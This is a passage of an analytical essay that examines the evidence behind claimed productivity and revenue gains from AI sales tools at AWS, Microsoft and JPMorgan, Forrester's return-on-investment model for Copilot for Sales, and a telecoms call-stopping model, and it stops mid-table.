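AWS's account managers write a long strategy document for each established customer every year. In its post of 3 April 2025, AWS said this took them up to 40 hours per customer in 2024, and that supporting staff spent a similar amount of time. In October 2024, AWS introduced an assistant that drafts sections such as the customer overview, industry analysis and business priorities.

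The assistant searches the web and collects CRM data, financial filings, news, earlier plans and any documents the account manager uploads. It drafts the sections in parallel and sends a Slack message when they are ready. The account manager then copies the useful sections into the plan, and can discard the industry analysis, for example, but keep the customer overview. A bad draft therefore creates less extra work than in the GDPval calculation, where a rejected draft meant writing the entire document by hand.

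The only evidence for the time saved is a quotation from an enterprise account manager, who said the assistant had saved "at least 15 hours" on a recent plan. AWS News' *How AWS Sales uses generative AI to streamline account planning* (2025), a digest of the post, changes this to "Account managers report saving 15+ hours per account plan", which reads like an average across many people. If that plan would have taken the full 40 hours, the saving was at least 37.5%. The usual saving could be much smaller, since AWS presumably quoted a satisfied user and 40 hours is the top of the range.

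The 15 hours saved on one plan are about six times what the average user saved with Account Summaries in the period AWS reported. An account manager who wrote five such plans a year would save 75 hours, or nearly 4% of a 2,000-hour working year. Drafting long documents that sellers must write anyway may therefore be a better use of the models than producing short summaries, provided that checking the drafts does not take up the time saved.

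A mid-market account manager described a different benefit. This person had struggled to write detailed plans for many customers and now used the assistant to produce basic ones. If nobody would have written these plans by hand, producing them saves no time and may take some. Their value depends on whether they help the seller serve customers better, which AWS did not measure.

### Scoring plans with Account Plan Pulse

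Sales managers at AWS used to review account plans by hand. In January 2025 the company introduced Account Plan Pulse. Sharma's *How Amazon Bedrock powers next-generation account planning at AWS* describes the software as a way to reduce review time and summarise plans for colleagues. Each day the software collects the plans that have changed, and a language model assesses them against 27 questions in 10 categories. The result is a score, the Account Plan Readiness Index, and a list of suggested improvements.

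In the August 2025 post, AWS credits Pulse with a 37% improvement in plan quality over the previous year. AWS does not say how it measured quality, though it probably used Pulse's own score. It also does not say who scored the previous year's plans, which account managers wrote before Pulse existed. If managers scored them, the comparison mixes two standards, and AWS itself calls the managers' judgements subjective. If Pulse scored them afterwards, the standard was the same, but only the later writers had received its suggestions. Those writers could raise their scores by answering the 27 questions more fully, whether or not the customer got a better plan. Some also used a model to help draft their plans, and a model that grades may favour text like its own.

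The model can give the same plan a different score when it assesses it again. AWS measures this variation with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean. Scores of 66, 70 and 74 have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 4, so the coefficient is about 6%. AWS uses the coefficient to correct the scores and sends plans outside set limits to a person. This makes the scores more consistent, but a model could consistently give high marks to a plan that misunderstands the customer. It would be better to test whether customers with higher-scoring plans later buy more. AWS listed connecting plans with customer outcomes as future work.

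AWS also reports that the time to complete, review and approve a plan fell by 52%. Pulse alone probably didn't halve the labour. If a plan takes 40 hours to write and 4 to review, abolishing the review would save 9%. Adding the 15 hours saved by the drafting assistant, which AWS had introduced three months before Pulse, would bring the saving to 43%. The 52% may therefore refer to calendar time, which includes days when a plan waits for a manager's approval. Shorter waits are useful, but they don't give the account manager more hours to sell.

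### From separate tools to one assistant

AWS's *Powering agentic AI sales strategy with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, published in May 2026, describes more than 20 specialised AI agents that AWS had given its sellers for tasks such as scheduling, compliance checks and product recommendations. Sellers had to know which agent to use, repeat the context and combine the answers by hand, all of which took time. Estimates of the savings from individual tools don't include this time, so adding them together would overstate the total saving.

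AWS responded by rebuilding Field Advisor so that sellers send every request to one assistant, which passes it to the right agent. The assistant can also update the CRM system, after showing the seller each change and getting approval. AWS reports that this feature saves some sellers "up to 2 hours per week", or 5% of a 40-hour week. It gives no average and does not explain how it arrived at the figure, but the feature could plausibly save more time than Account Summaries because sellers update records after nearly every meeting.

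*AWS re:Invent 2026* (Millward, 2026) quotes Julia White, AWS's chief marketing officer, as saying that customers who had added agents to their existing processes had seen some results, "but not exponential results". White advised firms to redesign the work from scratch, preferably with help from AWS's partners, whose services AWS was promoting at the event. A firm redesigning its account plans might first ask which customers need a 40-hour document, now that one model drafts much of it and another grades it.

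## Microsoft: the sales results of heavy Copilot users

Microsoft reports a larger sales gain among its own AI users than AWS does. Unlike AWS, it also describes the comparison behind its figure, though only in footnotes.

### Copilot in a seller's day

Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside office programs such as Outlook, Teams and Word, and Copilot for Sales connects it to the CRM system. According to Microsoft, a seller who opens a customer's email sees earlier messages, recent meetings and related opportunities beside it. Copilot also summarises deals before meetings and drafts replies using CRM data, including whether the customer has the budget and authority to buy.

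After a call, sellers can turn Copilot's recap into tasks and CRM updates with a few clicks and create an opportunity without leaving Outlook. Bob Lincavicks, a technical specialist in the sales organisation, no longer feels he has to spend 90% of a call taking notes.

Microsoft has since automated more of this work with agents. CX Today's *Microsoft Just Put Agentic AI Inside Every Sales and Service Conversation* reports the general release of Sales Agent, which summarises accounts and helps sellers record a customer's objections and commitments. *Bringing CRM into the flow of work and agents into business process* (Teper, 2026) describes other agents that sales teams can use in Microsoft Teams. The sales results below date from the first half of 2024, when the models were much weaker, so today's product may help sellers more than the one Microsoft measured.

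### The comparison in the footnotes

On a page of results from seven departments, Microsoft credits Copilot with 9.4% more revenue per seller in one business group, and with a 20% increase in close rates (usually another term for win rates) among "high users of the tool".

According to the footnotes, the data cover 687 sellers from January to June 2024. Microsoft compared light users with heavy users, who used Copilot "daily at least 50% of the time", presumably meaning on at least half of their working days. Microsoft does not define light use or give the size of each group. The 687 sellers may all be heavy users, because Microsoft's *Executive AI Briefing*, a slide deck, attributes the same results to 714 sellers with high usage.

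The often-quoted 5% rise in sales opportunities comes from a separate comparison, which covered 24,000 sellers from October 2023 to June 2024 and again compared heavy users with light users. Microsoft describes the result as an increase "across the entire sales organization", but a difference between two groups cannot show that. If half the sellers were heavy users and Copilot caused the whole difference, the organisation would have only 2.5% more opportunities than without it. *How we measured the business impact of Copilot on Sales at Microsoft* (Walsh, 2025) instead reports the figure as a 5% increase in the overall pipeline and gives the number of users as 30,000.

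Microsoft obtained the 9.4% and 20% figures from a feature of its own analytics software, according to *Introducing Copilot Analytics to measure AI impact on your business* (Khatri, 2024). A firm uploads its sales figures, and the software compares the averages for employees who use Copilot more with those for employees who use it less. Microsoft warns in the manual, *Copilot Business Outcome (Copilot Business Impact) report (preview)*, that it has not tested these differences for statistical significance and that differences in role or season may influence them. On its page of departmental results, Microsoft claims statistical significance for customer service, human resources, legal and IT, and describes several of those studies as experiments, but it makes neither claim for sales.

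Chance alone could produce a fairly large gap among 687 people. If half were heavy users and the standard deviation of revenue across sellers were 60% of the average, the margin of error on the gap would be about 9 percentage points either way, so a 9.4% result would barely exclude zero. If the standard deviation equalled the average, as it might where a few huge contracts dominate, the margin would be 15 points. Under the same assumptions, the margin for 24,000 sellers would be only 2.5 points, so the 5% result is much less likely to be due to chance.

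Choosing measures after seeing the results adds to the problem. Walsh advises firms to first check which of a variety of measures high usage affects most, and the software accepts up to five at a time. If Copilot use were unrelated to all of five independent measures, there would still be a 23% chance that at least one would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The chance is lower for sales measures because they overlap, but a firm that publishes the largest gaps will tend to overstate them.

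### Changing descriptions of the 20%

Microsoft has used the 20% figure to mean different things. In October 2024, Microsoft's *New autonomous agents scale your team like never before* said a sales team "closed 20% more deals". The next month, Khatri reported a 20% increase in close rates among high users, and in April 2025 Walsh reported a 20% increase in won deals. Two months later, Microsoft's *Embracing an AI-first strategy to revolutionize sales* (2025) reported 20% higher close rates for "sellers using Copilot", without mentioning how much they used it.

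Elsewhere, Microsoft writes that individual win rates "jumped by 20 percent" in the first few months after sellers adopted Copilot for Sales. That wording describes a change in the same people over time, but the footnotes describe a difference between groups. The footnotes also refer to Microsoft 365 Copilot and do not mention Copilot for Sales.

In July 2026, Microsoft presented the figure as a gain in speed. *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed* (2026) reports "20% faster deal closure", with a footnote to the same 687 sellers from 2024. *The New Benchmark for AI Progress*, a shorter version of the article, states explicitly that the time needed to close deals fell by 20%. The slide deck had already made both claims, with faster closure on one slide and more deals closed on another.

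The difference matters to a sales manager. Take a hypothetical light user with 100 opportunities, a quarter of which end in a deal after an average of 180 days:

| | Opportunities | Win rate | Deals won | Days to close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light user | 100 | 25% | 25 | 180 |
| 20% higher win rate | 100 | 30% | 30 | 180 |
| 20% more deals, same win rate | 120 | 25% | 30 | 180 |
| 20% less time per deal | 100 | 25% | 25 | 144 |

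The best-supported version of the claim is that heavy users had a higher win rate than light users. Microsoft's fullest footnotes accompany that wording, and Walsh lists the percentage of deals won among the measures the sales organisation chose to track. The footnotes give the sample and the comparison but no measure of time. Somebody may have misread "close rate", meaning the share of deals won, as the speed at which deals close. Judson Althoff, Microsoft's chief commercial officer, has spoken of "23% faster close rates", which could mean either.

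The win-rate version must also be consistent with the revenue figure. If heavy users won 20% more deals from the same number of opportunities but brought in only 9.4% more revenue, their average deal may have been about 9% smaller, or roughly half of their revenue may have come from sources that a higher win rate does not affect, such as existing contracts. Both explanations are plausible, and in either case a firm with a 20% higher win rate would gain less than 20% in revenue.

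### How strong sellers could produce the gap

A hypothetical example shows how large the selection bias in a comparison of heavy and light users can be. Suppose strong sellers bring in $1.2 million each and all others bring in $1.0 million, with or without Copilot. Strong sellers make up 72% of the heavy users and 23% of the light users. The averages are then:

**Heavy users: 0.72 × $1.2 million + 0.28 × $1.0 million = $1.144 million**

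**Light users: 0.23 × $1.2 million + 0.77 × $1.0 million = $1.046 million**

Heavy users bring in 9.4% more, even though the tool does nothing.

Microsoft's groups may have differed less than the groups in this example, but a much smaller imbalance can produce the same 9.4% gap if strong sellers are further ahead of the rest. If they bring in $1.5 million instead of $1.2 million, they need to make up only 57% of one group and 35% of the other. Strong sellers may be more talented, or they may just have a richer territory or customers who were already planning to buy.

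Heavy Copilot users may have sold more for reasons other than Copilot. Microsoft promoted the tool through contests and mentions encouraging a "competitive spirit" in its slide deck. People who respond to contests may also work harder to meet a sales target. A seller with ten active deals has more emails and meetings to summarise than a seller with two, so a full pipeline can cause heavy use. Sellers who were away for part of the six months, or who joined partway through, would have had less time both to use Copilot and to sell. The software filters out inactive employees, which may remove some of these cases.

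Walsh says the eager early adopters were "Modern Work" sellers, who sell Microsoft's workplace software. Walsh describes them as competitive and keenly aware that they had to meet their targets, and writes that high usage among those who stood out early "correlated with" more deals and revenue. If the light users sold other products, the comparison of heavy and light users would also reflect differences in demand for the products.

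Even a comparison within this group might not apply to other firms. In the footnotes, Microsoft calls the 687 people "sellers of Microsoft 365 Copilot", so they were probably selling the product they were using. Someone who uses Copilot every day can demonstrate it better and answer more of a customer's questions, which would increase revenue. An insurance company's sellers wouldn't get this benefit, because using Copilot doesn't teach them about insurance.

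### Reasons to expect a real effect

Copilot could plausibly raise sales. A seller who has read a summary of the last three meetings is less likely to ask the customer to repeat something, and timely reminders should help sellers forget fewer follow-ups. Jeremy Dollar, another Microsoft specialist, values having customer information available between calls more than the time saved.

The time saved could also be large enough to affect revenue. In Microsoft's survey, weekly users of Copilot for Sales estimated that they saved 90 minutes a week. If sellers spend 12 hours of a 40-hour week (30%) selling, another 90 minutes would increase their selling time by 12.5%. Revenue would rise by 9.4% if they spent three-quarters of the saved time selling and revenue grew in proportion to selling time. Both assumptions are generous, since sellers presumably already see their most promising customers.

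Microsoft's sales organisation repeats its analysis every month to check that the results still hold, according to Walsh. This can catch data errors and differences between the groups that appeared by chance in a single month. It does not remove selection bias, because a strong seller in March is usually still strong in April. The sample of 24,000 does not remove it either, because a larger sample reduces random error but not constant differences between the groups.

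Althoff has also offered a comparison that accounts for constant differences between sellers. ITPro's *Microsoft exec touts benefits of AI productivity gains* quotes him at an event in London as saying that the top quarter of Copilot users had 9% more revenue per head "against their own baseline" and 10% more pipeline. But the 9% also includes growth in the market, and Althoff said in the same speech that Microsoft's revenue was growing by a percentage in the mid-teens. If revenue rose by 15% and the number of sellers by 5%, the average seller would bring in 9.5% more even if Copilot had no effect.

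### Data that would settle the question

Microsoft could use its existing records to check whether Copilot caused the revenue gap between heavy and light users. It would need the same users' revenue from a year earlier, before they had Copilot. In the hypothetical figures below, the market grows by 10% and the 2024 gap is 9.4% in every case, so only the earlier figures distinguish the cases.

| | First half of 2023 | First half of 2024 | Growth |
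|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot has no effect: heavy users | $1.040 million | $1.144 million | 10% |
| Copilot has no effect: light users | $0.951 million | $1.046 million | 10% |
| Copilot causes the whole gap: heavy users | $0.951 million | $1.144 million | 20% |
| Copilot causes the whole gap: light users | $0.951 million | $1.046 million | 10% |

In the first case, heavy users improve by 10% on their own baseline even though Copilot has no effect, so Althoff's comparison would also give the wrong answer. The analyst has to compare heavy users' growth with light users' growth.

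Such an analysis should compare sellers of the same products with similar territories and targets. It should also separate deals that began before a seller used Copilot from those that began afterwards. Strategic deals take so long that many of the contracts signed in early 2024 must have been well under way in 2023. If heavy users had the same advantage on those older deals, Copilot would be a less likely cause of it.

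This method would still fail if some sellers received better territories in 2024 and used Copilot more because they were busier. Random assignment, which a trial at a large technology firm used, would solve that problem. Microsoft could also have given everyone a licence but chosen at random which teams received training and contests first. If those teams then used Copilot more and sold more, the extra sales would be hard to attribute to talent. The company knew how to organise an experiment, because its customer service department had run one with 600 participants in late 2023.

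Until Microsoft publishes something of this kind, 9.4% is a poor estimate of what another firm would gain, though Copilot may well have contributed part of that figure. A firm deciding whether to buy licences should be wary of using the full 9.4% in its budget or in a financial model like the one Microsoft paid Forrester (2024) to produce for Copilot for Sales.

### The doubling of customer-facing time

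In July 2026 Microsoft added that its sellers spend 50% of their time on customer-facing activities, up from 25%. It attributes the change to agents, including Researcher, Analyst and Sales Agent, that take on administrative and coordination tasks. Immediately afterwards, it reports the 9.4% revenue gain and the faster closing of deals.

These agents can't have caused the revenue gain, at least not in their current form, because the revenue data end in June 2024 and VentureBeat was still describing Researcher and Analyst as new in 2025. Microsoft gives no separate source for the time figures and doesn't say how many sellers they cover, when it measured them or whether the sellers estimated their own time. "Customer-facing" might mean only meetings and calls, or might include writing emails to customers.

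In a 40-hour week, the change would be from 10 hours to 20, so all other work would have to shrink by 10 hours. Microsoft's survey found a saving of 1.5 hours a week, and in June 2025 the company reported that one team was saving an average of four. Newer agents could have saved much more by 2026, but 10 hours would be two and a half times the best team average Microsoft had published a year earlier.

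The revenue and time figures are also hard to reconcile if both describe the same sellers. With twice as many customer hours and 9.4% more revenue, revenue per customer hour would have fallen by 45%. The extra hours could have gone to customers with little interest in buying, but more likely the two figures come from different groups or periods.

Microsoft could easily check the claim, because it already collects calendar and call data from its office software that show how much time sellers spend with customers. It could compare teams that received the agents early with teams that received them later, using one definition of customer-facing time throughout.

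### JPMorgan's advisers

JPMorgan, the largest US bank, reports a bigger rise in sales than Microsoft does, but the comparison behind it is weaker. Its private-client advisers serve wealthy individuals rather than businesses, but like enterprise sellers, they research a customer before a conversation and hope to sell something afterwards. Their AI tool, Coach, is a language-model assistant that retrieves market outlooks and other financial information, according to Euromoney's *The world's best for digital solutions 2025*.

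Reuters' *JPMorgan says AI helped boost sales, add clients in market turmoil* (2025) quotes Mike Urciuoli, the division's chief information officer, saying that advisers find the right information "up to 95% faster". At that rate, a 10-minute search would take 30 seconds. But "up to" indicates the best case, and the adviser still has to read the document and decide whether it suits the client.

JPMorgan also told Reuters that gross sales in asset and wealth management rose by 20% between 2023 and 2024, and that AI tools helped staff concentrate on the most valuable client work. This year-on-year comparison has no control group, so the increase also reflects other changes, such as hiring, new products and investor sentiment. Microsoft, by contrast, compared sellers over the same months, when both groups faced the same general economy.

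Mary Erdoes, who runs the division, has given a different reason for its growth. The Asian Banker quotes her as saying that the bank's investment performance "garners new clients as well as more assets". US share prices rose strongly in 2024, so clients would probably have invested more even without Coach.

The timing also makes it harder to attribute the sales increase to at least one of the bank's tools. Wee and Chanjaroen (2024), in *JPMorgan launches 'research analyst' chatbot to help staff with writing, new ideas*, reported the launch of its general assistant, LLM Suite, in late July 2024. If sales are normally spread evenly over the year, a tool that arrived in July would have to raise second-half sales by 40% to add 20% to the annual total. Fortune (2024) mentions a separate tool, Connect Coach, which already existed by then and is probably the same product as Coach. The first things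 to find out are how many advisers used it and from what date.

As at Microsoft, the claim has grown stronger with repetition. In 2025 JPMorgan described AI as "helping" while sales rose. By June 2026, Quartz (2026) was reporting that Derek Waldron, the bank's chief analytics officer, credited AI systems with driving the 20% rise. InvestmentNews wrote in *JPMorgan's new AI agents can work for hours without human input* (2026) that private-banking sales had increased by 20% "because of AI tools". The division cited had also narrowed from asset and wealth management to private banking. No new comparison supported either the stronger causal claim or the change of division.

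In May 2025, JPMorgan forecast that each adviser would serve 50% more clients within three to five years. To do that in the same hours, an adviser must spend a third less time on each client. Even if Coach made every search 95% faster, it would free enough hours by itself only if searching took up about 35% of an adviser's time. *J.P. Morgan vil hyre flere private banking-rådgivere trods kunstig intelligens* (Muff, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the bank still expected to employ more private-bank advisers. This may be because the bank is attracting clients faster than its advisers' capacity is growing. Comparing the number of clients per adviser before and after each team received Coach would show whether that capacity has grown.

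## Forrester's estimate of the return on Copilot for Sales

Microsoft paid the consultancy Forrester to write a business case for buying Copilot for Sales, which compares the expected benefits with the costs. Forrester's *The Projected Total Economic Impact Of Microsoft 365 Copilot For Sales* (2024) projects a return on investment of between 125% and 468% over three years. Return on investment is benefits minus costs, divided by costs, so 125% means $2.25 of benefit for every dollar spent. These forecasts are based on the product and its prices in 2024.

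### An invented company and three scenarios

Forrester interviewed 13 people at six firms that were piloting or beta-testing Copilot for Sales. Microsoft supplied the firms' names and commented on the study, though Forrester kept editorial control. Forrester also surveyed 222 people with influence over their company's AI strategy for sales. Some of their companies used the product and others were only considering it. Forrester asked about improvements they had seen or expected, so the survey averages combine the two. The interviewees predicted revenue increases of 1% to 10%.

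Forrester used these answers to build a composite company with $3 billion in annual revenue, 2,400 sellers and 120 sales operations staff who support them. Ten percent of these employees pilot the tool, 70% have it in the first year and all have it in the second. The low, medium and high scenarios differ in how thoroughly the company changes the way it sells. The amounts below are present values in millions of dollars, discounted at 10% a year.

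| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit on extra sales | 11.9 | 21.5 | 34.0 |
| Lower operating costs | 9.8 | 15.4 | 21.0 |
| Retention and training of new staff | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| **Total benefits** | **22.9** | **38.7** | **57.6** |
| Licences | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Implementation and administration | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| User training | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| **Total costs** | **10.1** | **10.1** | **10.1** |
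| **Return on investment** | **125%** | **282%** | **468%** |

Licences, at $50 per user per month, make up about a third of the cost. More than half is sellers' time, valued at $84.13 an hour. Each new user spends 8 hours in formal training, and every user spends 6 hours a year experimenting. Implementation takes three employees three months, and two employees then run the system permanently, with some outside help.

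Forrester raises the licence cost by 5% and the other costs by 15% to allow for risk. It does not reduce the benefits in the same way, so the three scenarios are the only allowance for uncertainty about them. In the medium scenario, about 89% of the undiscounted benefits come in the second and third years, which the pilots had not reached.

### Rebuilding the revenue line

Before Copilot, each seller in the composite company works on 125 qualified opportunities a year and wins 10% of them, at an average of $100,000. By the third year of the medium scenario, Forrester assumes 1.5% more opportunities, a win rate 3% higher (10.3% instead of 10%) and deals 1.25% larger:

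**Without Copilot: 2,400 × 125 × 10% × $100,000 = $3,000 million**

**With Copilot: 2,400 × 126.8 × 10.3% × $101,250 = $3,173.7 million**

The extra revenue is $173.7 million, or 5.8%. Forrester multiplies this by an operating margin of 8%, the share of revenue left after all the company's costs, to get $13.9 million of extra profit for that year. The higher win rate accounts for a little over half of that profit.

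These assumptions are fairly cautious compared with what Forrester heard. One sales executive reported that conversion rates had already risen from 45% to 65%. Even the high scenario's 8.2% increase in revenue is smaller than the 9.4% gap that Microsoft found between its heavy and light users.

However, the pilots could hardly have confirmed increases this small. In the medium scenario, the average seller wins 13.1 deals in the third year instead of 12.5, but chance would commonly raise or lower one seller's total by three. A randomised trial would need about 560 sellers in each group for a full year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Interviewees said pilots typically covered around 10% of users, which would be 350 sellers or fewer at five of the six firms.

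### Savings on staff, software and services

The largest saving in operating costs comes from hiring cheaper sellers. The composite company replaces 456 sellers a year, and by the third year of the medium scenario it fills a quarter of those posts with less experienced people, who cost 40% less than the usual $175,000. That saves about $8 million (114 × $70,000). Over three years, this saving accounts for 30% of all the benefits, and without it the return would fall from 282% to about 167%.

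The saving from hiring junior sellers depends on them selling as much as the people they replace. Forrester's revenue estimate applies the same higher win rate to every seller, including the new hires. If Copilot only makes up for a junior seller's inexperience, it can't also raise that seller above the old average, and Forrester has counted the same benefit twice. The savings estimate is cautious in another respect, because it counts each junior hire's lower salary only in the year of hiring, although the saving presumably continues.

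Forrester also assumes that spending on other sales software and on outside services falls by 5% by the third year. Before the allowance for risk, the software saving is $1,512,000, the same as the annual licence bill for all 2,520 users. A manager at a telecoms firm told Forrester that most of the €750,000 the firm spends on sales and bid-management software should disappear as contracts expire. This is the easiest benefit to check, because it depends on whether the firm renews those contracts.

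The remaining benefits are small. Fewer sellers resign, which saves $43,750 in hiring costs each time, and new ones learn the job faster.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Forrester's survey respondents estimated that Copilot saves 4.0 hours a week, but Forrester does not use that number to calculate the return. The share of saved time that is reused, which Forrester puts at 50%, affects only the line for new staff. Changing either number would therefore barely alter the result. To test their effect, the table below adds an assumption that Forrester does not make, that the extra sales are proportional to the number of reused hours.

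| Change to the medium scenario | Return on investment |
|---|---|
| None | 282% |
| Hours saved per week: 1.5 instead of 4.0 | 149% |
| Share of saved time reused: 25% instead of 50% | 173% |
| Margin on extra revenue: 4% instead of 8% | 176% |
| Margin on extra revenue: 30% instead of 8% | 866% |
| Share of all benefits credited to Copilot: 50% instead of 100% | 91% |
| Share of all benefits credited to Copilot: 25% instead of 100% | −5% |

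The 1.5 hours is what weekly users estimated in Microsoft's own survey. It roughly halves the return but leaves a good investment.

Of the assumptions in the estimate, the profit margin can raise the return most, and it matters more than any detail of the product. Forrester uses 8% because companies keep that share of revenue on average after paying for offices, management and the sales force. An extra deal won by the same sellers adds few of those costs, so a software firm might keep far more than 8% of the additional revenue, while a distributor that must buy the goods it resells might keep little more than 8%. Forrester's choice is reasonable for a cautious estimate.

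The share of the benefits credited to Copilot can lower the estimated return most, because it applies to every benefit and could in principle be zero. Forrester credits Copilot with all of the benefits, and the investment would break even if the share were about 26%. But Forrester also lists formal training and rethinking the sales process among the things that move a company towards the high scenario, and both might increase sales without any new software. The executive whose conversion rates rose sharply also described refined sales processes, better data and new dashboards. Separating these causes would require a comparison with similar sellers who got the training and the new process but not the tool.

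### Saved hours as cash, and the same hours twice

At Forrester's hourly cost, saving 4.0 hours a week for all 2,520 users would be worth $44 million a year. The composite company would save money only if it hired fewer people, paid less overtime or canceled an outside service. Otherwise it would still pay the same salaries, about $441 million, and its costs would not fall, although many business cases would list the $44 million as a benefit.

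The sales executive with the high conversion rates went further with this argument, saying that saving one minute on every email would bring in $3 million of extra revenue. The calculation is based on a minute of work being worth $1 and each dollar of cost producing $2.50 in revenue. It therefore counts 1.2 million separate minutes as if sellers could combine them into normal selling time.

The other error is to count both the saved time and the revenue that sellers produce with it. Adding half of the $44 million to the medium scenario would raise the third year's benefits from $26 million to $48 million. But a seller who spends a saved hour winning a deal has used up that hour, and the firm gets only the profit on the deal. Forrester therefore leaves out the value of sellers' saved time. It also leaves out better CRM data, since its value should already show up in sales. Forrester does assign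 a dollar value to new staff's time, but this makes up only 1.5% of the benefits.

### Minutes needed to cover a licence

The licence has become cheaper since 2024. Microsoft's *Flexible Copilot plans for every organization* lists Microsoft 365 Copilot at $30 per user per month for large firms in December 2026, with the Sales agent included. SAMexpert, a licensing consultancy, dates the inclusion of the sales features to October 2025. The time a seller must save to cover the price is:

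**Break-even minutes = monthly cost ÷ hourly cost × 60 ÷ share of time reused**

At Forrester's $84.13 an hour, with half of the saved time reused, this is 30 ÷ 84.13 × 60 ÷ 0.5, or 43 minutes a month. Most sellers could probably save that much, about two minutes per working day, on meeting notes alone.

Such a low threshold makes the purchase less risky, but the gain can be small even when the percentage return is high. Suppose a seller saves 90 minutes a month and reuses half of that time. The reused time is worth $63, so the return on the licence is 110%. The net gain is $33, or about 0.2% of what the seller costs the firm each month.

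The threshold also does not show how much time people save. The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) calculated that a mid-level official would need to redirect about 13 minutes a week to more valuable work to cover the licence, but it did not measure the time saved. The trial ran for 14 weeks in 2024 with 218 staff. Most participants used Copilot two or three times a week or less, and some gave up on it. The evaluators found no clear evidence of better work outcomes, although they thought the trial may have been too short to show any. These were officials using an older product, but any sales team also has a low threshold and an unknown saving.

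If only a quarter of a firm's sellers use the tool, each of them has to save 171 minutes a month to cover the cost of all the licences, compared with 43 if every seller uses it.

### Data, checking and usage charges

The training and administration costs in Forrester's estimate further raise the time users must save to break even. In the third year, with the licence at today's price, the composite company's total cost is about $104 per user per month. If half of the saved time is reused, each user must save 148 minutes a month to cover that cost, three and a half times as much as for the licence alone.

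Forrester's estimate of implementation costs leaves little for cleaning up CRM data. Its interviewees mentioned that work, but the study doesn't list it as a separate cost. If each of the 2,400 sellers spent four hours correcting old records, their time would cost $808,000, which is more than the $558,000 Forrester estimated for all implementation and administration in the pilot and first year.

The firm must also check who can open which files. Microsoft says Copilot follows a firm's existing security settings. If an employee once shared a confidential price list with the whole company by mistake, any seller may therefore find it by asking Copilot a simple question. Forrester's interviewees said their implementation work included setting permissions and excluding some data from the system.

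Checking what the model writes takes time every day. IDM's *Treasury Copilot Trial Reveals Mixed Results* quotes a participant in the Australian trial who said that Copilot "often created fictional information". A seller who spends 10 minutes a day checking uses 210 minutes a month, so the tool has to save 253 minutes a month for the net saving to reach the 43-minute threshold. Subtracting the checking time from a revenue forecast as well would count it twice, because sellers who are busy checking already work on fewer deals.

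Agents add a charge that hardly existed when Forrester did its study. Copilot Cowork carries out longer tasks across several programs, and customers pay for it by use, on top of the licence, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026). The price of a task depends on the model, the information it retrieves, the other software it uses and how long it runs. Microsoft's *Copilot Credits licensing guidance* sets the price at one cent per credit, with discounts of 5% to 20% for firms that pay a year ahead, though unused credits expire. Four agents in Microsoft's CRM system, including ones for qualifying leads and researching sales, also require credits. The Sales Premium licence includes 1,000 credits a month, worth $10.

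Microsoft plans a default limit of 4,000 credits per user per month, or about $40, for smaller firms. Microsoft says this would cover weekly meeting preparation, inbox sorting and pipeline reviews, plus two tender responses and a pitch deck (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing To Dec. 1*). If the drafts are good, the tender responses alone could easily repay the $40, which is the cost of about half an hour of a seller's time. Microsoft has since postponed the change to early 2027 (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing Again, Citing Partner Feedback*).

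| Monthly cost per user | Minutes to save if all are reused | Minutes to save if half are reused |
|---|---|---|
| Licence: $30 | 21 | 43 |
| Licence and $40 of usage: $70 | 50 | 100 |
| Licence, training and administration: $104 | 74 | 148 |
| All of these: $144 | 103 | 205 |

If every user in Forrester's composite company spent $40 a month on agents, usage would cost $1.2 million a year, more than the $0.9 million for licences. Microsoft expects the cost of usage to fall as models get cheaper, but sellers may then give agents more work. In Forrester's medium scenario, the cheaper licence by itself raises the return from 282% to 344%, and adding $40 of monthly usage per user lowers it to 235%.

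## A European telecoms firm: using call transcripts to decide when to stop

Forrester values a seller's hour at what the employer pays for it, which leaves out the sales the seller could have made by spending that hour on a different customer. Manzoor and colleagues built a language model to take those lost sales into account. It reads the transcript of a live sales call and decides whether the seller should continue or quit. It never speaks to the customer and, unlike the system Qiu and colleagues tested, doesn't supply answers during the call.

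Sellers at a large telecoms firm phoned its mobile subscribers to offer them a new electricity contract. In one month, 79 sellers made 11,627 calls, and 5.5% ended in a sale. Successful calls lasted 630 seconds on average and failed ones 169, but there were so many failed calls that they took up 82% of the time on the phone.

### The value of waiting

At each decision point t, the model sees the transcript so far and chooses to wait or quit. Waiting has a reward w(t), which is negative because it uses time. Ending the call has a reward q(t), which is the value of the sale if the customer has bought and zero otherwise. V(t) is the most the seller can expect to gain from that point on:

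**V(t) = the larger of q(t) and w(t) + E[V(t+1)]**

E stands for the average over all the ways the call might go next. The seller should quit when q(t) is the larger of the two.

Manzoor and colleagues count each sale as 1 and charge for time at the rate the firm normally turns it into sales:

**Cost per second = success rate ÷ average call duration = 0.055 ÷ 195 = 0.00028 sales**

That is about one sale per hour. If a sale were worth €60, a minute on the phone would cost about €1.

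In a hypothetical call with decision points at 60 and 90 seconds, the chance of a sale is 2% after 60 seconds. Quitting then would gain nothing more, but staying to the end whatever happens would lose about 75 cents on average, because a 2% chance of a sale doesn't make up for the time a failed call usually wastes.

The seller can also wait 30 seconds, at a cost of 50 cents, and then decide. Suppose one customer in five asks about the price by then, which raises the chance of a sale to 10%, and with the other four the chance falls to zero. If the customer asks, a successful call takes another 9 minutes and a failed one another 1.3 minutes, so continuing is worth:

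**10% × (€60 − €9) − 90% × €1.30 = €3.93**

If the customer doesn't ask, the seller quits. The value of waiting at 60 seconds is therefore:

**20% × €3.93 − €0.50 = €0.29**

This is more than zero, so the seller should wait, even though committing to the whole call would lose money. At 90 seconds, continuing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a sale is above about 2.5%, less than half the average success rate, so sellers should stay on many calls that will probably fail.

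### Learning from finished calls

Nobody can calculate these values for every possible transcript, so Manzoor and colleagues used hindsight. Once a call is over, simple arithmetic gives the reward for each point at which the seller could have stopped. Ascarza (2026), in *Agentic AI for Frontline Decision-Making*, sets out the method in symbols. With the hypothetical €60 sale, two average calls look like this:

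| Past call | Quit at 60 s | Quit at 90 s | Never quit | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed after 169 s | −€1.00 | −€1.50 | −€2.82 | Quit at 60 s |
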